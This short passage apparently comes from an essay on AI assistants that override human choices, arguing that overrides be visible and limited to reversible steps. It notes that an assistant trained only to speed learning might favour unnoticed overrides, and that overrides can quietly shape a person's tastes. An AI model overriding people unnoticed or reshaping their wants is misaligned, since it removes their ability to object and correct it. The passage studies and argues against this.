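Overrides have to be visible because the human can't veto one they don't notice. The work on influence supports this, since people can hardly object to an assistant shaping their tastes if they think every choice was their own. Visibility may slow learning slightly, because people learn less from imposed actions. An assistant trained only to speed up learning might therefore come to favour unnoticed overrides.

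The ten-evening example supports limiting overrides to reversible steps. Overriding once and then deferring works well there because the human can refuse on the second evening. If the first evening can't be undone, refusing then may be too late, and the decision depends on the assistant's estimate alone. The assistant needs the human's permission before taking an irreversible step, and if the human can't judge the danger either, the assistant has no good grounds for asking.

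Even a step that the human can reverse may change what they want. A newcomer can leave a casino and go home at any time, but if the visit has given them a taste for gambling, the assistant can't undo that.
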